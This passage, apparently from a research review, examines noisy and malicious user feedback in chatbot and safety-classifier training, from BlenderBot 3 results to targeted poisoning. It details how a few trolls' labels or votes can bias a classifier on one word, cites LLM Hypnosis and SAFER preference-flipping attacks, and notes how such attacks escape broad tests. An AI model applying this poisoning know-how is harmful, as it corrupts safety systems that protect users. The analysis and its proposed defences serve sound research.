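Xu and colleagues also used the classifiers to retrain the chatbot. They trained a 3-billion-parameter version to imitate replies marked good and avoid replies marked bad, then scored its new replies with their best classifier, which was trained on all three kinds of data. Training directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings raised the share of good replies from 83.3% to 85.1%. When they first trained a classifier on those ratings and used it to mark every reply the bot had given, the share rose to 89.5%. With marks from the best classifier, it rose to 90.4%, but that figure is somewhat inflated because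 the same classifier also scored the new replies.

Training a classifier on unreliable ratings can therefore improve a chatbot more than training the chatbot on them directly. The classifier marks the 96% of replies that nobody rated and may reduce the effect of some individual errors. The improvement did not extend to safety. In the most hostile test conversations, the bot retrained on the best classifier's marks gave a safe reply 59.8% of the time, down from 64.2% before. Xu and colleagues suggest that the classifier's marks reflected too many qualities besides safety, and that some replies it marked good may still have been unsafe. They got safe replies more than 99% of the time only after adding training examples specifically about safety.

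For the full-size BlenderBot 3x, the researchers also discarded good examples from people who had sent unsafe messages. Workers rated 94.4% of the new bot's replies good, up from 85.3% for the old bot, and 0.4% inappropriate, down from 1.3%. The new bot differed in several ways, including three rounds of retraining, so these figures don't show how much the filtering contributed.

### The updated safety classifier

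The labels from workers also allowed Xu and colleagues to update the safety classifier that had screened the bot's conversations. They report F1 for the unsafe class:

| Test data | Old classifier | Updated classifier |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 deployment | 51.4 | 98.4 |
| Bot Adversarial Dialogue | 80.5 | 80.5 |
| Wikipedia comments | 84.0 | 84.4 |
| Dinan's standard messages | 93.6 | 93.8 |
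| Dinan's adversarial messages | 86.2 | 78.7 |

The first row makes the old classifier look much worse than it was. Suppose the bot drafts 1,000 unsafe replies and the classifier catches 900. The bot changes the subject instead of sending those 900, so the recorded conversations contain only the 100 unsafe replies that the classifier missed. Tested on those recordings, the classifier would catch none of the unsafe replies, although it had caught 90% of them during the conversations. Dinan's first classifier scored zero on adversarial messages for the same reason. The old BlenderBot classifier may have scored above zero because the deployment data also includes people's own messages, which stayed in the record even when the classifier flagged them.

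The updated classifier's score of 98.4 shows that it learned to recognize the old one's mistakes, not that F1 on ordinary traffic rose by 47 points. The score may also be high because the classifier trained on messages from the same service, where a persistent user might send the same provocation many times.

Performance was unaffected on three of the four public datasets, but F1 fell by 7.5 points on Dinan's adversarial messages, even though Xu and colleagues write that performance on the public datasets was unaffected. People chatting with BlenderBot may have been blunter than workers who were trying to get past a classifier, so training on the new examples could have made the classifier less sensitive to subtle insults. The workers who judged the conversations may also have missed some subtle insults and labelled them safe.

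### What the simulation got right

In the deployment, bad behaviour clustered in particular people, as SafetyMix had suggested it would. *BlenderBot 3* reports that people who sent one unsafe message were more likely than others to send more. Soft PURR's advantage over message-level scoring depended on this clustering.

Removing contributors helped much less with real ratings than in the simulation. Against plain trolls in SafetyMix, it lowered the error by about a quarter, from 31% to 23%. On BlenderBot's ratings, it lowered it by only about a fifteenth, from 19.3% to 18.0%. The two error measures differ, but the gap is large enough to need an explanation.

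Part of the explanation is probably that each person gave so few ratings. Conversations with any ratings had only two or three on average, whereas SafetyMix contributors label about ten messages each. In the earlier example, where the checking model is wrong a quarter of the time, dropping anyone with at least two disagreements in three ratings would remove 72% of plain trolls and 16% of helpers. Dropping anyone with at least five disagreements in ten ratings removed 91% of plain trolls and 8% of helpers. Some people had several conversations, which would give the filter more ratings to use, but many had only one.

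Every false label in SafetyMix comes from a troll. But if most disagreements between BlenderBot's users and the workers were honest, removing contributors would mainly have excluded people with unusual standards.

SafetyMix contains no ratings of a bot's replies, so it could not have shown that hostile users would often rate those replies honestly. A filter for a service like BlenderBot needs separate evidence about a user's messages and about the ratings that user gives.

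The updated safety classifier's drop in performance on adversarial messages confirms a weakness in SafetyMix's test, which contains only standard messages. A developer who had checked the classifier with that kind of test would have seen F1 rise from 93.6 to 93.8 and concluded that the update had not made it worse.

### Feedback from users of newer chatbots

Later chatbots have many more users, but most never click a rating, so researchers have looked for feedback in what people write next, such as "great job" or "that's wrong". Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied such replies in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, using two public collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS.

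Requests that led to praise scored slightly higher for toxicity on Perspective than randomly chosen ones. Some people praised a model for answering an improper request instead of refusing it. In LMSYS, some of the praise came from users who were trying to talk the model into harmful tasks. A developer who took praise as a sign that a reply was safe would mislabel these replies as safe, even though the users were sincerely pleased.

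Complaints can also make a safe reply look bad. *WildReward* (2026), which also draws on WildChat, describes users giving negative feedback after a model had correctly refused a sensitive request. Together, the two findings suggest that user satisfaction is an especially poor substitute for a safety label when the user wants something unsafe. However, Liu and colleagues found that fewer than 3% of replies were refusals, so these complaints may have little effect on a general measure of quality.

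Estimates of how often users give feedback vary widely. *WildReward* examined 10,000 follow-up messages and classed about 82% as neutral and 17% as negative, leaving about 1% for praise. Liu and colleagues found feedback in more than half of users' later messages, but they labelled only 109 conversations by hand and counted rephrased requests as negative feedback. They also asked GPT-4o-mini to find feedback in whole conversations, but it was unreliable. It found 36% of the messages that contained any, and 61% of those it picked out were correct.

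Knowing what a user disliked may be more useful than knowing only that they disliked something. *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (Xu, Ung and colleagues, 2022) reported that, in tests with paid workers, a chatbot improved more from feedback about which step had failed than from good-or-bad ratings. Liu and colleagues later got mixed results with real conversations, where using the content of complaints helped a model on short questions written by researchers but not on longer, more complex ones.

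Meta's more recent work with the public relies less on signals from users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company improved chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger over 15 versions. The researchers report that user signals remained noisy despite extensive filtering, so their main training signal came from trained annotators who compared replies. They tried predicting five kinds of user behaviour, including hearts, thumbs and written comments, but used only two, whether a person gave a thumbs up and whether they continued the conversation within ten minutes. They used these only to help choose training examples.

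Other researchers are more optimistic about user feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trains a chatbot on heart reactions, which are rare but correlate with whether people keep using the service. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) argues that users supply information a language model cannot find for itself. Even if both claims are true, the feedback may not be a good source of toxicity labels, because people may return to a chatbot for saying things that others would consider toxic.

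Most of these studies measure how reliable feedback is on average, which matters less if a few people choose their ratings to achieve a particular result. According to *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users is enough to make a language model repeat false information to everyone else.

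## Targeted poisoning by a small share of contributors

A troll may want to change a classifier's answers only on one word, topic or group. For example, someone with a grudge against a company might want the classifier to flag every mention of its name. Security researchers call this targeted poisoning, and they call an attempt to raise a model's overall error indiscriminate poisoning. Indiscriminate poisoning takes a great many false labels, but targeted poisoning can take very few, and the usual tests may not reveal it.

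### Twenty labels in ten thousand

Suppose 1,000 people send ten messages each, and a tenth of the messages are unsafe. Honest contributors mention bicycles in five harmless messages and mark all five safe. Two trolls use their 20 messages to say harmless things about bicycles and mark all 20 unsafe. Only 0.2% of the 10,000 labels are false, but 20 of the 25 messages about bicycles are labeled unsafe.

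If the classifier used only the word "bicycle", it would minimize its loss by giving messages with that word a 0.8 probability of being unsafe. The real effect could be smaller because the classifier also uses the other words in a message, and a pretrained network has already been trained on ordinary text that mentions bicycles, but only five messages in the training data contradict the trolls' labels.

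Even if the classifier flagged every harmless message about bicycles, its balanced error on honest people's messages would rise by only about 0.03 percentage points. A test set of 1,000 messages from honest people would have a 60% chance of not mentioning bicycles.

If the trolls had scattered their 20 false labels at random, the chance of even one landing on the five honest bicycle messages would be about 1%. Reducing overall accuracy takes far more false labels. In the experiment on Yelp reviews, flipping 20% of the labels, equivalent to 2,000 in a set of 10,000, raised GPT-2's error by only 0.6 percentage points.

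More honest messages about a word make it harder to poison, but adding messages on other subjects doesn't help. With 200 honest messages about bicycles, the trolls' 20 would be 9% of the messages on that subject. If the developer instead collected another 90,000 messages on other subjects, the trolls would still supply 20 of the 25 about bicycles. New slang, rare names and small minority groups are therefore the easiest targets. Kearns and Li's limits on malicious noise don't rule out targeted poisoning, because they concern error on a whole class of messages, and an attack on one word barely changes that error.

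### How many labels change one prediction

In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how many training labels an attacker must change to alter a classifier's decision on a single message. They studied linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each feature of a message and flag the message if the total is high enough. They assumed that the attacker can change the training labels but not the messages, and does not know how the developer trains the classifier.

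Gupta and colleagues define robustness as the smallest number of label changes after which some linear classifier fits every training label and also gives the attacker's answer on the target. Finding this number exactly is NP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly for every large dataset. They therefore calculate a range. For the lower limit, they divide the data into small parts, solve each part exactly and add up the results. For the upper limit, they add many copies of the target with the attacker's label, train a classifier and count how many of the original labels it gets wrong.

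In one case, changing two labels among about 1,400 handwritten digits made it possible for a linear classifier to classify a particular 0 as a 4. Training may not produce that classifier, however. When the researchers changed the labels they had identified for each digit and trained new classifiers, the classifiers gave the intended answer only 17% of the time on average.

The hate-speech data is closer to the problem here. It has 9,632 training examples, and the upper limit averaged 1,072 label changes (11% of the labels) when the classifier used word-based features and 891 (9%) when it used BERT features. Both seem far too many for a few trolls to supply.

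The upper limit is probably too high, however. The definition requires the classifier to fit every label, so the count includes training examples that an ordinary linear classifier would get wrong without any attack. The limit also varied little between targets, with a standard deviation of 16 to 18 labels, which suggests that these ordinary mistakes make up most of it. On the same data, an older method that requires knowing the developer's model found solutions averaging 373 and 593 label changes, although it failed for 3–4% of the targets. On 6,920 sentences labelled for sentiment, it needed an average of 67 changes, or 1% of the labels.

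The study shows that some predictions are very fragile, but its lower limits for hate speech averaged less than one label, which leaves a wide range for a typical hateful message. It also assumes the attacker can change any label in the dataset, while a member of the public can usually supply only their own.

### Operation Google

In September 2016, users of the message board 4chan tried to turn "Google" into a toxic word. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, had just announced Conversation AI, a project to detect online abuse. Its president, Jared Cohen, claimed that the tool was far more accurate than keyword filters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google subsidiary Jigsaw uses machine learning to fight online harassment* (2016). 4chan users responded with "Operation Google", replacing slurs for ethnic and religious groups with names such as "Google", "Skype" and "Yahoo". The New Statesman quoted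 a September 23 tweet that used the campaign's hashtag.

The trolls' stated aim was to sabotage Conversation AI by making it associate the new words with the old slurs, so that Google would end up censoring its own name. Couts reported this in *Racist trolls are using code words to screw over Google*, based on comments from 4chan. BuzzFeed News' *Racist Social Media Users Have A New Code To Avoid Censorship* described the same goal.

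Other reports treated the words as a way to avoid detection. The Jewish Chronicle wrote that people were believed to have adopted them to get around Google's technology, and Mic's *4chan's new racist code* described both the plan to sabotage Conversation AI and the use of the slang to escape Twitter's moderators. These two purposes conflict, because the sabotage could work only if the classifier learned the code, and then the words would no longer hide abuse. Couts wrote that the meaning was not supposed to be secret, at least at first, but that many people then began using the words in earnest.

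The campaign changed how some people wrote. BuzzFeed News found Twitter accounts using the code, many of which supported Donald Trump. But these reports don't measure whether Conversation AI changed, for example by comparing its scores for harmless sentences about Google before and after the campaign.

Couts predicted that the plan would fail because Google Search did not use Conversation AI and because the tool could distinguish racist uses of "Google" from ordinary ones. The first reason makes it unlikely that Google would have disappeared from its own search results, but the plan could still have caused errors in comment moderation. The second is open to some doubt. Couts gave no test results for it, and Kumar and colleagues later found that Perspective, the service that grew out of the project, overrated the toxicity of many comments whose swearing didn't bother readers.

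Operation Google did not need false labels, because correctly labeled racist posts containing "Google" could teach a classifier to associate the word with toxicity, as with the insults about bicycles in the earlier example. The posts would also have had to reach Jigsaw's training data. Even then, "Google" would have been a difficult target because people mention it so often. In a dataset with 500 harmless mentions of Google and five of Skittles, another of the code words, trolls would need more than 500 abusive posts to make most mentions of "Google" toxic, but only six for "Skittles".

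Any remaining trace of the campaign will soon be hard to test for, because Perspective will stay active only until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind.

### What a few hundred votes can do

The best evidence that ordinary users could carry out a targeted attack comes from chatbots that learn from thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. In *LLM Hypnosis*, the attacker can write prompts and vote on the replies, but cannot write the replies or access the training system. The researchers simulated this with open models of about 7 billion parameters. Their standard training set had 2,000 examples, of which 200 (10%) came from the attacker and the rest from a public dataset of ordinary feedback.

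The attacks were meant to make the model accept an invented animal as real, repeat false financial news and write code with a security flaw. The tests used both multiple-choice questions with two options and open questions. The table shows how often the main model gave the attacker's answer in the standard setting.

| Target | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after | Open questions, after |
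|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 5% | 51–65% | No clear effect |
| False financial news | 34% | 81% | No clear effect |
| Insecure code | Not given | 53% | 60% |

A model that chose at random between two answers would pick the false one half the time. The results of 51% and 53% could therefore mean that the attack made the model's choices close to random without making it favor the attacker's answer. The financial news result is well above chance, but the model already chose the false answer there a third of the time before the attack.

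The effect on open questions matters more, because people rarely give a chatbot two answers to choose from. For the animal and the financial news, the model went back to its original answers even when the attacker supplied 40% of 5,000 examples. When the attacker supplied half of 10,000 examples, the model gave the attacker's answer 16% of the time. The attack produced insecure code much more easily. The researchers suggest this is because it strengthened a habit the model already had rather than replacing something the model knew.

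On multiple-choice questions about financial news, the number of malicious votes mattered more than their share. With 100 malicious examples and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false answer 73% of the time. According to the researchers, this happens because the malicious examples all push the model in one direction, while most ordinary feedback concerns something else and doesn't counteract them. For the same reason, two trolls can dominate what a classifier learns about the word "bicycle", even from a large dataset.

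The training method also made a large difference. Most of the experiments used KTO, which learns from separate good and bad votes. The paper describes the effects of direct preference optimization as comparable, but gives figures of only 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open questions. It also acknowledges that the experiments covered a small range of examples and that commercial systems may have safeguards the researchers couldn't examine. None of the experiments trained a toxicity classifier.

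### Choosing which preferences to flip

Developers also train chatbots on pairs of replies, with a label for the better one. A reward model learns from these pairs to score new replies, so a flipped label teaches it to prefer the worse reply. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, compared randomly chosen flips with flips of the pairs that did most to teach safety. They used about 102,000 pairs and tested each reward model on safety and on general chat. These are the scores for the smaller of their two models:

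| Labels flipped | Safety, random flips | Safety, chosen flips | Chat, random flips | Chat, chosen flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 92.3 | 89.4 | 89.4 |
| 0.5% | 93.2 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 89.1 |
| 1% | 91.9 | 79.7 | 89.9 | 89.1 |
| 2.5% | 92.0 | 78.1 | 88.3 | 87.7 |
| 5% | 92.8 | 71.8 | 84.1 | 91.3 |

Random flips hardly affected safety even at 5%. About 500 well-chosen flips (0.5%) lowered the safety score by nine points, or eight for the larger model. Chat scores stayed almost level under the targeted attack, so a developer who tested only general chat would have missed it.

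The attacker in this experiment could see the whole dataset, had a reward model trained on it, and could reverse anybody's label. A dishonest employee or an intruder fits that description better than a chatbot user does. A group of users might approximate the attack by voting only on conversations about safety, but they could not pick the most influential pairs nearly as precisely.

Theoretical work gives a less alarming answer about how many labels an attacker needs. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, studied an attacker who adds new pairs to push a model towards a chosen pattern of behaviour. According to Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, that analysis implies that the number of added pairs must grow in proportion to the original dataset. Yang and colleagues themselves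 studied flips of existing labels, and prove that in a simplified model the attacker needs at least

G / (2β)

flips to reach the target exactly. Here G measures how strongly the original labels would pull the model away from the attacker's target, and β is a training setting. The bound holds because one flip can cancel at most 2β of that pull. If G is 20 and β is 0.1, the attacker needs at least 100 flips. Some targets are out of reach with any number of flips, because an attacker who can only reverse existing comparisons may not have suitable ones to reverse.

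This seems to conflict with the finding in *LLM Hypnosis* that the share of malicious feedback matters little. A likely explanation is that the theory of added pairs concerns the model's behaviour as a whole, so almost all honest data can help counteract the attack. Only feedback on the same subject can counteract a false claim about that subject. If honest users often voted on questions about the same financial news, the attacker would probably need many more votes.

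The most direct result on classifiers is in *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which tested a safety classifier retrained on users' submissions. Poisoning about 1% of the training data could make the classifier flag up to 100% of some kinds of harmless request or miss up to 96% of harmful ones.

### Limits on each contributor's influence

A developer could limit how many messages about any one word each person can add to the training data. With a limit of two, the two trolls in the bicycle example would contribute four messages against five honest ones, and most of the labels would be correct again. The trolls would need ten accounts to get all 20 false labels into the data.

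The limit per contributor should be a fixed number of messages rather than a percentage of the dataset. *LLM Hypnosis* found that 100 malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones were enough to affect multiple-choice answers, so a rule that let each person supply 1% of the feedback would have allowed nearly the whole attack. However, a fixed limit also discards most of what an honest cycling enthusiast writes about bicycles, and those messages help protect the word from poisoning.

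This kind of limit is still only a proposed defence against targeted poisoning. Konstantinov and Lampert tested weights that spread influence over many sources, but the corrupted sources in their experiment were damaged throughout. A troll who labels everything correctly except messages about bicycles would look much more trustworthy than those sources. Limits per account also depend on the developer's ability to stop one person from opening many accounts.

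### Trusted data and filters

Random checking is a poor way to find a targeted attack. If the developer paid people to relabel a random 500 of the 10,000 messages, the sample would contain only one or two about bicycles on average, and a 28% chance remains that it would contain none. One false label in 500 would look like an honest mistake.

A more efficient method would be to look for words that are much more common in messages marked unsafe than in those marked safe, then have people check every message that contains them. For "bicycle", that means 25 messages. Many of the words on such a list would be real insults, so the developer would still have a lot to check. In a campaign like Operation Google, the checkers would find that the labels were correct, and the developer would then have to add harmless messages that use the same words.

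The message-level filters described earlier could make things worse. With three folds, the model that checks a bicycle message has trained on about 17 other bicycle messages, most falsely marked unsafe. The filter may therefore pass the trolls' labels and flag the five honest ones. Keeping each contributor's messages together in one fold would help only if both trolls fell in the same fold, a roughly one-in-three chance.

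Researchers have measured two ways of cleaning data, but tested neither against an actual attack. Gupta and colleagues relabelled examples to match their nearest neighbours. This increased the average number of label changes an attacker would need in 2 of 15 datasets and reduced it in the other 13. The reductions may partly reflect their measure, because the count includes ordinary mistakes, and neighbour-matching can reduce those by making the data easier to fit. Shi and colleagues removed the 4% of pairs that seemed to do least for safety, and the smaller model's safety score rose from 92.3 to 94.2. They used the original data and did not test whether the method would repair a dataset they had poisoned.

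### Checks before release

The developer can also test the finished classifier on particular words and groups by writing 20 harmless sentences for each word and counting how many the classifier flags. If its normal false-alarm rate is 10%, it should flag about two. It would flag six or more by chance about 1% of the time, while a classifier that flagged 80% of harmless bicycle messages would almost certainly flag more than six. A check of 5,000 words would produce around 56 false alarms by chance, which a person could review. The developer would need a second set of sentences, containing insults, to find words that make the classifier miss insults because of the trolls' labels.

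Names of ethnic and religious groups belong on the list even if nobody suspects sabotage. If most of the training messages that mention a group are abusive, the classifier may learn to flag the group's name even from honest labels. The title of Roberts (2017), *Google's Jigsaw Expands Troll-Fighting Tool Amid Concerns of Racial Bias*, indicates that Jigsaw's own tool faced such concerns within a year of Operation Google.

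There is good evidence that broad tests are not enough. Chat scores did not reveal the damage to safety in Shi's experiment, and in *LLM Hypnosis* the score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63% to around 60% after the attack on the invented animal. Narrow tests revealed the changes, but the researchers knew what to test for because they had chosen the targets. Neither study measures how often a developer who doesn't know the target would find it, and an attacker could choose a word that the developer doesn't test.

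### Training in delayed batches

Training in large, delayed batches, as Meta planned for BlenderBot 3, doesn't make false labels less harmful once training begins. The attacks in *LLM Hypnosis* worked on models trained on a fixed collection of feedback, so batch training alone would not have stopped them.

The delay is useful only if the developer uses it to look for signs of an attack. A jump from five bicycle messages in one batch to 25 in the next would be worth investigating. The developer could also run the old and new classifiers on the same messages and look for the words where their answers differ most. These studies did not test either check, and a patient troll could avoid the first by sending one or two messages in each batch.
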